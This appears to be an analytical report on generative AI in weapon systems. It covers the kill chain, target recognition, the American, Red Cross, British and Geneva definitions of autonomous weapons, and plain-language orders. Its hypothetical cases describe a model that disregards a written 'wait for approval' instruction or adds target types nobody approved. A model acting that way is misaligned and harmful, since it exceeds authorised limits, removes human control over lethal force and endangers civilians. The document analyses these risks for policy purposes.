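# Generative AI in Weapon Systems: Autonomy and Human Oversight

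## What generative models can do in a weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades, and almost all of them rely on narrow target recognition, which is software that only matches sensor data against a fixed set of target types. Armed forces are now adding generative models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and produce text, images, code or plans of action. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A generative model can turn a spoken order into instructions for a drone, describe the scene in a video feed or draft a list of targets.

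Governments wrote most of their definitions and rules for autonomous weapons with narrower software in mind. Whether those rules still fit depends on what generative models can do that the earlier software could not, and at what stage of an attack they do it.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it the kill chain. Armed forces cut it up in different ways, but six steps cover most versions:

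1. Find. A sensor (a camera, a radar, a radio receiver) picks up something that may matter.
2. Identify. An analyst or a program works out what it is: a tank, a tractor, a tank that burned out last week.
3. Select. Someone or something picks which of the identified objects to attack.
4. Decide. A person with authority weighs the attack: whether the object is a lawful target, how much civilian harm to expect, which weapon to use, whether to attack at all.
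5. Engage. The weapon goes to the target and strikes.
6. Assess. People or sensors check the result, and the sequence may start again.

Selecting a target and deciding to attack it are hard to separate in practice. A drone pilot who taps on a tank on the screen does both at once. When a weapon selects and engages targets by itself, nobody makes a decision about any particular target. The last human decision was to launch, and it covered whatever the weapon might find. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns how far the decision to launch can stand in for a decision about each target.

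Two stock phrases describe the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot engage until an operator approves the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon engages unless a supervising operator stops it. The phrases describe how a force uses a weapon, so the same hardware can fall under either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril markets it with an "operator on the loop", since the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Neither phrase covers how long the operator has to decide, what the operator can see, or whether the operator has any basis for refusing.

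### How narrow target recognition works

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is the classic radar-homing munition. It circles over an area while its receiver searches for radar signals. The software measures each signal's frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses, then compares these values with a stored library of enemy radars. The drone dives at the source if they match and keeps circling if they don't. Each stored entry is a target profile, a description of a target type that is set before use and compared with what the weapon's sensors detect. Just Security counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Because the Harpy detects only radar pulses, it will not mistake a bus for a radar, but it also cannot register that a radar stands next to a hospital.

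To build an image classifier, developers collect images, pay people to label what each one shows, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels. The list of labels is fixed, and the network gives each picture one score for each label. The software reports a target when a score passes a threshold. A network that wasn't trained on excavators can't label one as an excavator, so an excavator that looks a bit like a tank either scores as a tank or falls below the threshold.

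Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. One of the country's training platforms holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A human operator makes the final choice of target. The drone then locks on and continues by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In practice, it flies the last few hundred metres this way, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

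Narrow software can probably go further than that and make a weapon fully autonomous without any generative model on board. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication parts for operator control. In combat, the drones appeared to choose targets independently and to use painted markings to fly in groups. The conclusion is only "likely" because this evidence comes largely from one side of the war. More generally, CSIS credits Russia's progress to narrowly defined machine-learning functions built into drones, and describes no breakthrough in large general models.

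### What a generative model does differently

Unlike the classifier above, models that combine vision and language learn from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text. *Open-vocabulary* detectors build on this training. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) describes how they convert a region of a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), convert a phrase into another vector, and score the match by how closely the two agree. A user can therefore type any phrase for the detector to score, rather than being limited to the classifier's *K* possible outputs.

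*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Draper, an American research laboratory. A user with no technical training defines the target just before the system runs, with a few written descriptions, a few example images, or both. The system's first application was a harmless one, finding unexploded munitions on airfield runways.

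Such a detector still returns only boxes and scores, so it falls between narrow recognition and a fully generative model. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and produces a written answer. Without retraining, the same model can identify whether a tank has burned out, name the vehicle closest to a bridge, or suggest why people are running. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes this as a shift from recognising separate objects to interpreting how objects and people relate. In theory, this could help a weapon distinguish combatants from civilians, or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Current models also make confident errors, which Boulanin discusses at least as extensively as the benefits.

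An instruction such as "ignore vehicles that are on fire" can change a generative model's output without changing its weights. A target profile can therefore be a sentence that someone rewrites minutes before launch. A comparable change to a classifier would require new labelled images and retraining.

Generative models can also plan and use tools. Developers give the model a goal and a list of software functions it may call, such as "fly to these coordinates" or "point the camera here". The model writes a call in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the model writes the next call. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control*, vision-language-action models take in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and output commands for the robot directly.

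Planning is attractive in weapons because it offers what Boulanin calls adaptiveness. Designers of older autonomous systems had to foresee the situations their machines would meet, and a system could perform poorly or fail in a situation they had missed. A model with general knowledge of the world might handle some of these situations, but it might also produce a plan that its commander never intended.

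Generative models can also contribute to a weapon without being installed in it. For example, developers can use them to make synthetic images, such as pictures of vehicles in bad light, for training an ordinary classifier. The resulting weapon contains only narrow software. Researchers disagree about whether such images improve or degrade recognition.

### Where a model can sit

A vision-language model on the munition can take over identifying targets. Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) tested this in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* using models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), small enough to run on a drone's computer. In place of drone footage, they recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6. A lightweight open-vocabulary detector, prompted with the words "military tank", picked one frame from each clip. The vision-language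 model then had to judge either whether the frame showed a tank or whether the vehicle still worked.

Two of the four models rejected all 15 false alarms, which included trucks and excavators. In judging damage, the best model was right 97.5% of the time, while another mistook most of the intact vehicles for wrecks. The models ran on a laptop and took roughly two to thirteen seconds per image. Speed seems to be becoming less of an obstacle. *TriCLE* (2026), a system that sorts pictures of aircraft by type, runs a 4-billion-parameter model in 1.48 seconds within 8 gigabytes of memory. Both systems are laboratory work, and neither was tested on a weapon.

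In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and two partners opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wants people to give commands in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (DIU, 2026). OpenAI is involved through two of the competing companies. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting.

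The full challenge requires much more than translation. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the orchestrator must make a detailed plan and adapt it to new information without asking for new orders, partly because jamming may cut it off from humans. The technology is still being tested, and as of 19 November 2026, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that results would become public only when the challenge ends.

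Generative models can act as mission planners. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan (2026) present a proof of concept in which language-model agents, under human supervision, convert an operator's ordinary-language commands into structured calls to existing autopilot software. The autopilots still fly the aircraft.

**The coordinator of several weapons.** In February 2026 the American start-up Scout AI demonstrated its own model, Fury, running a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to its press release (Scout AI, 2026), a commander stated the aim of the mission, Fury drew up a plan, and the commander approved it. Fury then assigned tasks to each vehicle in ordinary language and revised them as conditions changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, the model redirected the others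 and sequenced the next actions without a new order. The company describes this as keeping a human "in the loop for supervision", which confuses being in the loop with being on the loop. The commander was in the loop for the plan but appears from this description to have been on the loop for everything after it. OODA Loop, summarising a visit by TechCrunch, reports that the company intends Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon afterwards.

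Barkley and colleagues tested a smaller chain of the same kind. "Scout" agents described three objects in text, and a "commander" agent used only those descriptions to choose where to send a single attack drone. Two of the models picked the working tank in all five scenarios. This is weak evidence of tactical judgment, because the commander's instructions already stated that a working tank poses the greatest threat, and the grading sheet lists the same objective, A, as the right answer. The test does show that such a chain can run offline on modest hardware.

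The US military has recently used a generative model in headquarters software that proposes targets. The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence, and Anthropic's model Claude is one component. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by The Decoder. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Not all of this can be attributed to Claude, because it is part of a larger targeting system, as Defense One (2026) stresses.

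The one clear case of wartime use is also the one furthest from the munition. Boulanin expected something like this in April 2025, arguing that generative models fell short of the reliability militaries demand of critical weapon software and that support work such as intelligence analysis would come first. Boulanin's paper also listed software that supports targeting among the uses that call for special care, so the pattern is only partly reassuring.

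Other ideas are still proposals. Barkley and colleagues suggest munitions that lie dormant until a visual trigger activates them, then gather information and carry out orders. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and execute actions in several steps.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, each close to something that exists or that someone is trying to build, separate the issues:

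- **Case A.** A munition carries an image classifier with a fixed list of targets. Its maker replaces the classifier with a vision-language model and keeps the list exactly as it was.
- **Case B.** A commander tells a group of armed drones, in ordinary language, to stop enemy armour from reaching a bridge. The commander names no individual vehicle.
- **Case C.** A model at headquarters writes a ranked list of targets. An officer reads the list and approves it, and crews then carry out the strikes with conventional weapons.
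- **Case D.** A chain of agents assigns sensors, pairs weapons with targets and sends out the orders to fire. The attacks go ahead unless a human vetoes them.

Each case raises two questions. One is whether the generative model turns a system into an autonomous weapon system by definition. The other is whether oversight now requires people to test, see or approve more than it did with narrow software. The answers can differ. If the V2U is autonomous today, it would still be autonomous if a vision-language model replaced its present software, but anyone who had learned how the old software fails would have to learn how the new model fails. In case C, no weapon selects anything by itself, but the officer still has to judge a list that a model composed. Boulanin holds that generative AI in weapons mostly worsens risks that people have discussed for years. If that is correct, the definitions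 could stay largely as they are while the demands on the people in charge increased.

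## How autonomous weapons are defined

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon agree that it selects and engages targets without human intervention, but they differ on whether a weapon qualifies because of what it can do or because of what its owner intends it to do. The two criteria usually give the same result for a radar-homing drone such as the Harpy, which can do only one thing. A generative model can do many things its owner has told it not to do, so whether a weapon that uses one counts as autonomous can depend on small differences in a definition's wording.

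### The American categories

According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition comes from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

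The 2012 text ended with "a human operator." Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a human still makes the assessment, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. So if one AI agent finds a target and a second approves it, no operator has intervened, and the weapon is still autonomous.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if an operator can stop its engagements.

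After activation, a semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator selects, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target after a human has picked it are semi-autonomous. So are homing missiles that lock on after launch, if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model. This limit becomes important once orders are given in ordinary language.

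A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets by itself, but whose owner plans to use it only on targets an operator picks, seems to meet both definitions. The directive deals with this overlap by requiring a system with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous system is exempt from that process only if it has no mode that is intended to work autonomously.

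Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The exemption covers only the review, so these systems still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

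### The Red Cross and Britain

The International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the idea that a few "critical functions" make a weapon autonomous. Many weapons navigate or diagnose their own faults automatically, but this does not require a new category. Sari traces how the organisation's wording changed. In 2014 it listed four functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. From 2015 it listed only selecting and attacking, but defined selecting broadly enough to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Its 2026 wording covers weapon systems that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention".

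According to a 2021 Red Cross position paper, a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then strikes when information from its sensors matches a target profile. The person does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The American definition is based on a weapon's capabilities rather than on how it operates in use.

Britain long used a much narrower definition. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note and a 2017 doctrine publication reserved "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings, choose between courses of action and bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. According to the 2011 note, it would also in effect be self-aware and understand a situation as well as a human does. No such machine existed, so no British weapon was autonomous under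 this definition.

Whether the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Its makers designed it to search, detect, evaluate threats, track, fire and check the result with no operator input during the engagement. That makes it autonomous under the American wording, though probably exempt from senior review. According to Sari, Britain held in 2018 that the Phalanx could detect a target using parameters its controller had set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

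In the same year a House of Lords committee criticised the British definition as out of step with those of other governments, and Britain has since moved towards the common wording. A 2022 policy paper opposed systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" and ruled out building them, but it did not define "autonomous weapon". In December 2023 another Lords committee expressed surprise in *Proceed with Caution* that the government had no operational definition of the term, and urged it to adopt one. In diplomacy, at least, Britain now works with the text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026. Its delegation "warmly" welcomed that text at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

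### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva elements

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, after what the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) describes as intense negotiations into the night, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a report listing elements that a future agreement might contain. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that these elements create no new treaty obligations, and that in November the treaty's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

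Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which diplomats call a characterization. Sari reproduces the adopted wording in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

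The word "identifying" took years to settle. The table follows Sari's history of the drafts and ends with the adopted text.

| Date | Functions | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | identification, selection *or* engagement | With "or", autonomy in one function could be enough |
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage | The draft also covered systems that support these tasks |
| November 2024 | identify and/or select, and engage | The support clause disappeared |
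| May 2025 | select and engage | The chair explained that "select" includes identifying |
| 5 September 2025 | identify, select and engage | A definition of "identify" came in |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage | That definition went out; a clause on human-set parameters came in |
| June 2026 | identify, select and engage | An exception for targets that people determine came in |
| September 2026 | capable of identifying, selecting and engaging | "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated"; loss of life came in |

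Each verb joined by "and" in a definition of autonomous weapons adds something a weapon must do before the definition covers it. If the definition requires a weapon to identify targets as well as select and engage them, and a human writes the target profile while the weapon searches for matches, a government could argue that the human did the identifying and the definition does not apply. That argument would exclude almost every existing autonomous weapon. Many delegations preferred "select and engage" for this reason. Others answered that identifying and selecting are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could cover weapons nobody meant to discuss. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from disarmament campaigners, lists the question among the most debated of the September 2025 session.

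The Red Cross, which ten years earlier had treated identifying targets as part of selecting them, now proposed mentioning identification separately again and adding a safeguard. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, includes a version of that safeguard, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Some delegations then worried that the clause covered ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, so the June 2026 draft excluded cases in which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The American directive avoids most of this problem by defining target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

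The meaning of "identify" remained unsettled, and Sari counts at least five uses of the word in the group's debates. They range from detecting with a sensor that something is there to judging that it is a lawful military target. Between these are confirming that an object is the one the operator already chose, matching an object to a stored profile, and drawing up that profile before launch. Sari concludes that identification is never fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon, because humans always do some of this work.

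### Capability and purpose

Delegations also disagreed about weapons that can do more than their makers advertise. Some wanted the definition to cover only systems *designed to* kill autonomously. Ireland objected on 31 August that this wording would open another loophole, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

A gun turret that the US Marine Corps has picked to shoot down drones illustrates the problem. Its maker markets it against drones, but it can also track and target people, as TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports. Under a test of purpose, it is an anti-drone gun. Under a test of capability, its ability to target people counts as well. (Whether it is autonomous depends on something else, namely whether it can fire without an operator.)

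Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record the understanding behind paragraph 25. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", the chair said, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Under this understanding, the characterization does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered wording based on either test and left it out.

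The chair reads "capable of" as also applying to the manner of attack, including the words about loss of life. On this reading, a drone that could kill a crew is covered even when it destroys only an empty truck. South Korea had asked for a reference to lethal force in the main sentence. Panama opposed any narrowing of the definition because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property.

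This statement is not part of paragraph 25 itself, but nobody contested it when the chair invited comments directly afterwards. Turkey did put its own reading of the report on record. It said that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, and that the report neither rules out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand nor requires constant direct human control. Turkey did not propose another definition, but its reading limited how much anyone could later rely on this one.

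### The argument that nothing changes

A simple argument holds that generative models make no difference to any of this:

1. The definitions depend on the functions a weapon performs.
2. A generative model is just another way of performing those functions.
3. So a weapon with a generative model belongs in the same category as the same weapon without one.

The American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions mention no particular software, sensor or level of intelligence. They are technology-neutral, meaning that they depend on what a system does and not on how it is built. In the August debate, Nigeria praised paragraph 25 as clear, functional and "technologically neutral". The chair later told states that the text was meant to stay useful for years to come. The old British definition is the exception, because it depends on what the machine understands.

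The Geneva text nearly lost its neutrality. A definition of "identify" introduced on 5 September 2025 described a system that scans its environment and matches a person or object "against a pre-determined target profile". This fits a Harpy or an image classifier. But a generative model might work out for itself, from a general order, which objects are worth attacking, without any pre-determined profile. A lawyer could have argued that such a weapon did not "identify" anything. On that reading, the definition would have excluded the most independent weapons while still covering simpler ones. The group dropped the wording by December.

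A technology-neutral definition does not make every rule technology-neutral. The December 2025 draft stated that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". Another United Nations transcript records that the chair removed a reference to technology on 3 September 2026 because some rules concern only particular kinds of weapon. That reference appears to have been in the same provision.

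A generative model can interpret how the objects in a scene relate, as Boulanin described. This is a real difference from matching objects to labels, and it affects how people should test a weapon and how they can anticipate its mistakes. It is not a reason to reclassify the weapon, however, so an objection to Premise 2 on this ground fails. A munition that attacks a tank no person picked has selected and engaged a target, whether it matched the tank to a label or reasoned about it in sentences.

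The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that the new software does not change the weapon's functions. If a model lets a weapon choose targets that an operator used to choose, the weapon changes category because of that added function, and it would also change category if engineers added the function with a classifier. The argument therefore shows that the presence of a generative model alone does not make a weapon autonomous, but it cannot show that adding one never changes a weapon's category.

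### Case A

In case A, a manufacturer replaces a munition's image classifier with a vision-language model and keeps the same target list. The munition's functions stay the same by assumption, so the argument should hold in this case.

Replacing a munition's classifier with a more capable model does not change how these definitions classify the weapon. A munition that works like a Harpy, attacking anything on its list, selects and engages targets without an operator both before and after the change, so it remains autonomous under the American and Red Cross wordings. Paragraph 25 also still covers it, since the fact that humans drew up the list does not exclude it. If an operator picks each target and the classifier only keeps the munition on course, the weapon remains semi-autonomous, because a better tracker does not change who picks the targets. Under the old British definition, the munition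 that attacks from a list is not autonomous before or after the change, because checking a fixed list is not acting on anyone's higher-level intent, however capable the model is.

A munition's category does not depend on its underlying technology, but changing that technology can require new approval. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms change so substantially that they fall outside what the reviewers approved. Replacing a small classifier with a model of several billion parameters could plausibly require one, although the directive sets no threshold. Systems exempt from senior review must still be tested after changes. The December 2025 Geneva draft similarly recommended a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

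The swap also changes the target list from a part of the network into an instruction to the model or a filter on its answers. This doesn't change the category of case A, because a weapon that picks among the listed targets without an operator is already autonomous. The change matters much more when the instruction restraining the model is "wait for approval".

### Able to select, but told not to

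A manufacturer could equip an armed drone with a general-purpose model that can pick targets competently, but configure the drone not to pick them. If autonomy depends on capability, is this drone autonomous?

Paragraph 25 applies to a combination of weapons and components, so the first thing to ask is what the whole drone can do. A model that could choose a target if someone let it is not enough. The answer depends on how the manufacturer has restrained it:

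- The model describes the video feed to an operator, and nothing connects its output to steering or weapon release. However clever the model is, the drone cannot select and engage anything by itself.
- The model can request a strike, but the weapon releases only on a code from the operator's console. The drone is still not capable of attacking alone, unless someone alters it.
- A menu setting turns human approval on or off. The drone is capable of attacking alone, and the setting decides whether it does so today.
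- The model controls the weapon, and a written instruction tells it to wait for approval. Nothing else stops it. The drone is capable of attacking alone, and may do so without anyone changing a setting if the model misreads the instruction.

Restraining a weapon with instructions in ordinary language is specific to generative models. Engineers have long built weapons with locks and switches that inspectors can examine. An instruction restrains a model only as far as the model follows it, and tests can sample the model's behaviour but cannot prove that it will always comply.

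The Geneva text does not specify how broadly "capable" applies. If it covers anything a drone could do after a software update, most drones with a camera, a decent computer and a warhead are already autonomous weapons, and the category is too broad to be useful. If it covers only what the current settings allow, a manufacturer can avoid the definition by shipping every drone with the approval requirement switched on and leaving the crew to switch it off when jamming begins. A workable reading would cover whatever the crew or the model could make the drone do in the field without new parts or new software. This would exclude the drone whose approval requirement is locked in code, but include those that rely on a menu setting or a written instruction. No state has adopted this test, but it fits the chair's statement better than either extreme.

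Sari has another concern about the breadth of "capable". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded things that merely help it. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The phrase that replaced it, "operating together", is looser. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it and suggests in EJIL:Talk! that parts of a network might now count simply because they are capable of contributing to an attack. A general-purpose model is a very clear example of such a part, since it can contribute to nearly every step.

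The American directive classifies some of these drones differently because it relies on intention. The drone with a menu setting has two modes, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. The drone with only a written instruction is harder to classify. Its owner can truthfully state that nobody intends it to work autonomously, and an instruction to a model is not obviously a "mode of operation", so the drone might pass as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. The directive provides some protection against this. Officials must document the claim that a system needs no review, and commanders may not use or modify a system beyond what its approval covers. Testing should also look for unanticipated behaviour. But the classification would still depend on a statement of how the model is meant to behave, and the model may not behave that way.

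### Capable of autonomy, used with approval

Many armed drones will probably be able to attack on their own, even though in practice their operators will approve each target. The Altius is already close to this. Its manufacturer has described it both as working under a supervising operator and as leaving the final decision to one.

Under the American definition, a drone with a usable autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon even if nobody ever turns that mode on. The Red Cross definition, read literally, covers the drone only in attacks where it selects and engages targets without human intervention.

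Paragraph 25 combines the two approaches awkwardly. Its main sentence defines weapons by capability, which includes the drone, but its exception excludes the drone if people determine the specific target themselves in a particular attack. Read literally, the same drone could fall outside the definition when an operator picks out a tank, then inside it the next day when the radio link fails and the drone searches for targets without an operator. New Zealand recognised this risk in August. It wanted the exception read narrowly, with no suggestion that such systems or uses escape safeguards that would otherwise apply.

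Ireland, following Brazil, argued that the longer a weapon operates after launch and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original judgment about the target becomes. Brazil therefore proposed tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

The exception also doesn't specify what counts as determining a target. An operator who studies a video feed and chooses one tank has determined a target. It is much less clear that an operator who accepts a model's suggestion after two seconds has done so. No definition of the weapon can settle that, because it depends on what the operator knew and whether they could have refused the suggestion. Sari makes the related proposal that definitions should focus less on which verbs to list and how to join them, and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right for drones that can switch between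 the two ways of working, because the division of work can change from one attack to the next while the hardware stays the same.

### The British threshold today

When Britain adopted its demanding definition, nothing met it, and critics suspected that nothing ever would. Generative models make the test worth running again.

In behavioural terms, the British definition described a system that takes in a general aim, perceives its surroundings, chooses between courses of action and brings about the desired state without relying on human oversight. Current projects aim for nearly the same behaviour. The plain-language commands that the Pentagon wants its orchestrator to accept could count as higher-level intent and direction, and Scout AI's Fury planned its demonstration mission from a commander's stated aim. A human approved Fury's plan first, but the British definition allowed human oversight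 as long as the system did not depend on it.

On this reading, generative models have met parts of the threshold in demonstrations, but there is little evidence for more than that. Scout AI's account comes from its own press release, and a planned demonstration shows little about how a system behaves when an enemy is trying to mislead it. Sari considers it unrealistic, for now, to expect a weapon in the field to run the whole target selection process, from discovering candidates to validating them. The weapon would need something close to the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters, as well as judgment about which sources to trust. The small models that Barkley and colleagues ran offline recognised tanks and picked between three objects, which is far less than the whole process requires.

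The 2011 explanation required an autonomous system to be in effect self-aware and to understand its situation as a human would, which no test of a drone could confirm. Under this standard, the Ministry of Defence could keep denying that any weapon was autonomous, however well the weapon carried out general orders. If the ministry judged weapons by their behaviour alone, it might have to admit that some prototypes were getting close to autonomy.

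Functional definitions put a 1990s Harpy in the same category as a group of drones that plans its own mission from a spoken aim. The British definition would separate the two, but to classify the drones, an officer would first have to decide whether a language model understands an order, which is a good reason not to return to that definition.

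## What selecting a target means when orders are in ordinary language

An officer can work out what a language model did with an order without settling whether the model understood it. The officer can ask who or what did each of three tasks: deciding which kinds of objects the drones could attack, finding one, and committing a weapon to it. Sari argues that how people and machines divide these tasks matters more than which verbs a definition uses. With narrow software, the division is fairly easy to trace because someone has to choose the target types before the weapon can do anything. When a commander gives an order in ordinary language, the model may choose the target types because no person has.

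### Selection in stages

Sari describes selection as choosing between alternatives using some criteria, and armed forces do it in stages. NATO's procedure for planned attacks starts with a political decision by the alliance's governing council, which approves the sets of targets that staff may consider. Analysts find possible targets within those sets and build a file on each one. Other staff check that the intelligence is accurate and recent. Each target undergoes a formal legal review, and some objects go on a no-strike list. The commander ranks and approves the remaining targets. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the approved target. When a target appears unexpectedly, a single team may apply the same checks in quick succession.

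No existing weapon applies all of these filters. With the Harpy, people decided that enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library of signals and set how close a match must be. The drone then picks the particular radar. Sari would drop "identify" from the Geneva definition and read "select" broadly, because listing the two functions separately suggests that either a person or a machine performs each one entirely, when in practice they share both.

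Sari also reports a "widespread working assumption" that autonomous weapons "do not define their own target sets". People set the target profile, and the weapon looks for matches. Both systems that Sari analyses in detail fit this assumption: the Harpy and a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Sari imagines sending the second weapon to search an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would classify the vehicles it found, rank them and divide the attack among them. It would do far more than the Harpy does, but people would still have chosen both categories of target.

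The assumption describes how weapons have worked so far, but neither the American directive nor paragraph 25 requires it. Sari notes that it could start to fail when a system adjusts its own target profiles, or its own threshold for a match, because the system may then be doing more than applying a category that people approved. A model that writes the target profile from a sentence goes considerably further.

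### The bridge

In case B, a commander tells a group of armed drones to stop enemy armour from reaching a bridge. Between that sentence and an explosion, the system has five things to do:

1. Parse the order. The model turns the sentence into a structured task, with something to prevent, a type of enemy force and a place. It has to work out from the map and earlier messages which bridge the commander means.
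2. Infer the aim. The commander may want to protect the bridge or to keep tanks off the far bank, and the sentence doesn't specify which. Destroying the bridge would certainly stop armour from reaching it, but a commander who planned to cross it tomorrow would be furious.
3. Derive target types. "Armour" plainly includes tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. It is less clear whether it includes an armoured recovery vehicle, which tows broken tanks. An armoured ambulance can have the same hull as a troop carrier, and the law protects it. Fuel trucks aren't armour at all, but tanks that are far from the bridge may never get there without them, so a model working from the aim has a good military reason to add them.
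4. Match objects. The drones compare what their cameras detect with the types on the list.
5. Assign weapons. With six drones and eleven vehicles, something has to decide which vehicles to leave alone.

A narrow system can carry out the same mission if a staff officer first reads the order, draws a box around the approach roads, selects "tank" and "infantry fighting vehicle" from a menu, sets a time limit and launches the drones. The table shows where the target category comes from in each version.

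| Step | With a language model | With a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the order | The commander's word, "armour" | The commander's word, "armour" |
| Infer the aim | The model's inference shapes the category | The officer's inference shapes the category |
| Derive target types | The commander supplies the core; the model draws the edges and may add types | The officer picks from a menu that engineers built |
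| Match objects | The list the model derived | The types the officer ticked |
| Assign weapons | The same list, ranked by the model | The same types, ranked by a preset rule |

Both versions are autonomous weapons, because both attack vehicles that no person picked. The language model infers the aim and chooses the target types, which an officer used to do before launch. The officer could make the same mistakes, and might well tick "armoured vehicle" without thinking about ambulances. But the officer couldn't accidentally send the narrow drones after fuel trucks, since that would require a separate tick and a classifier trained to recognise fuel trucks.

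How far the working assumption fails depends on how engineers build the system. They could require the model to fill in a form that accepts only approved target types, and to stop if the order doesn't fit. People would then still set the outer limits of the category, much as they do with the menu. If the model instead interprets "armour" from its general knowledge, it produces the target profile from a word that people supply. If it may also add types that serve the aim, it defines at least part of its own target set, which the assumption rules out.

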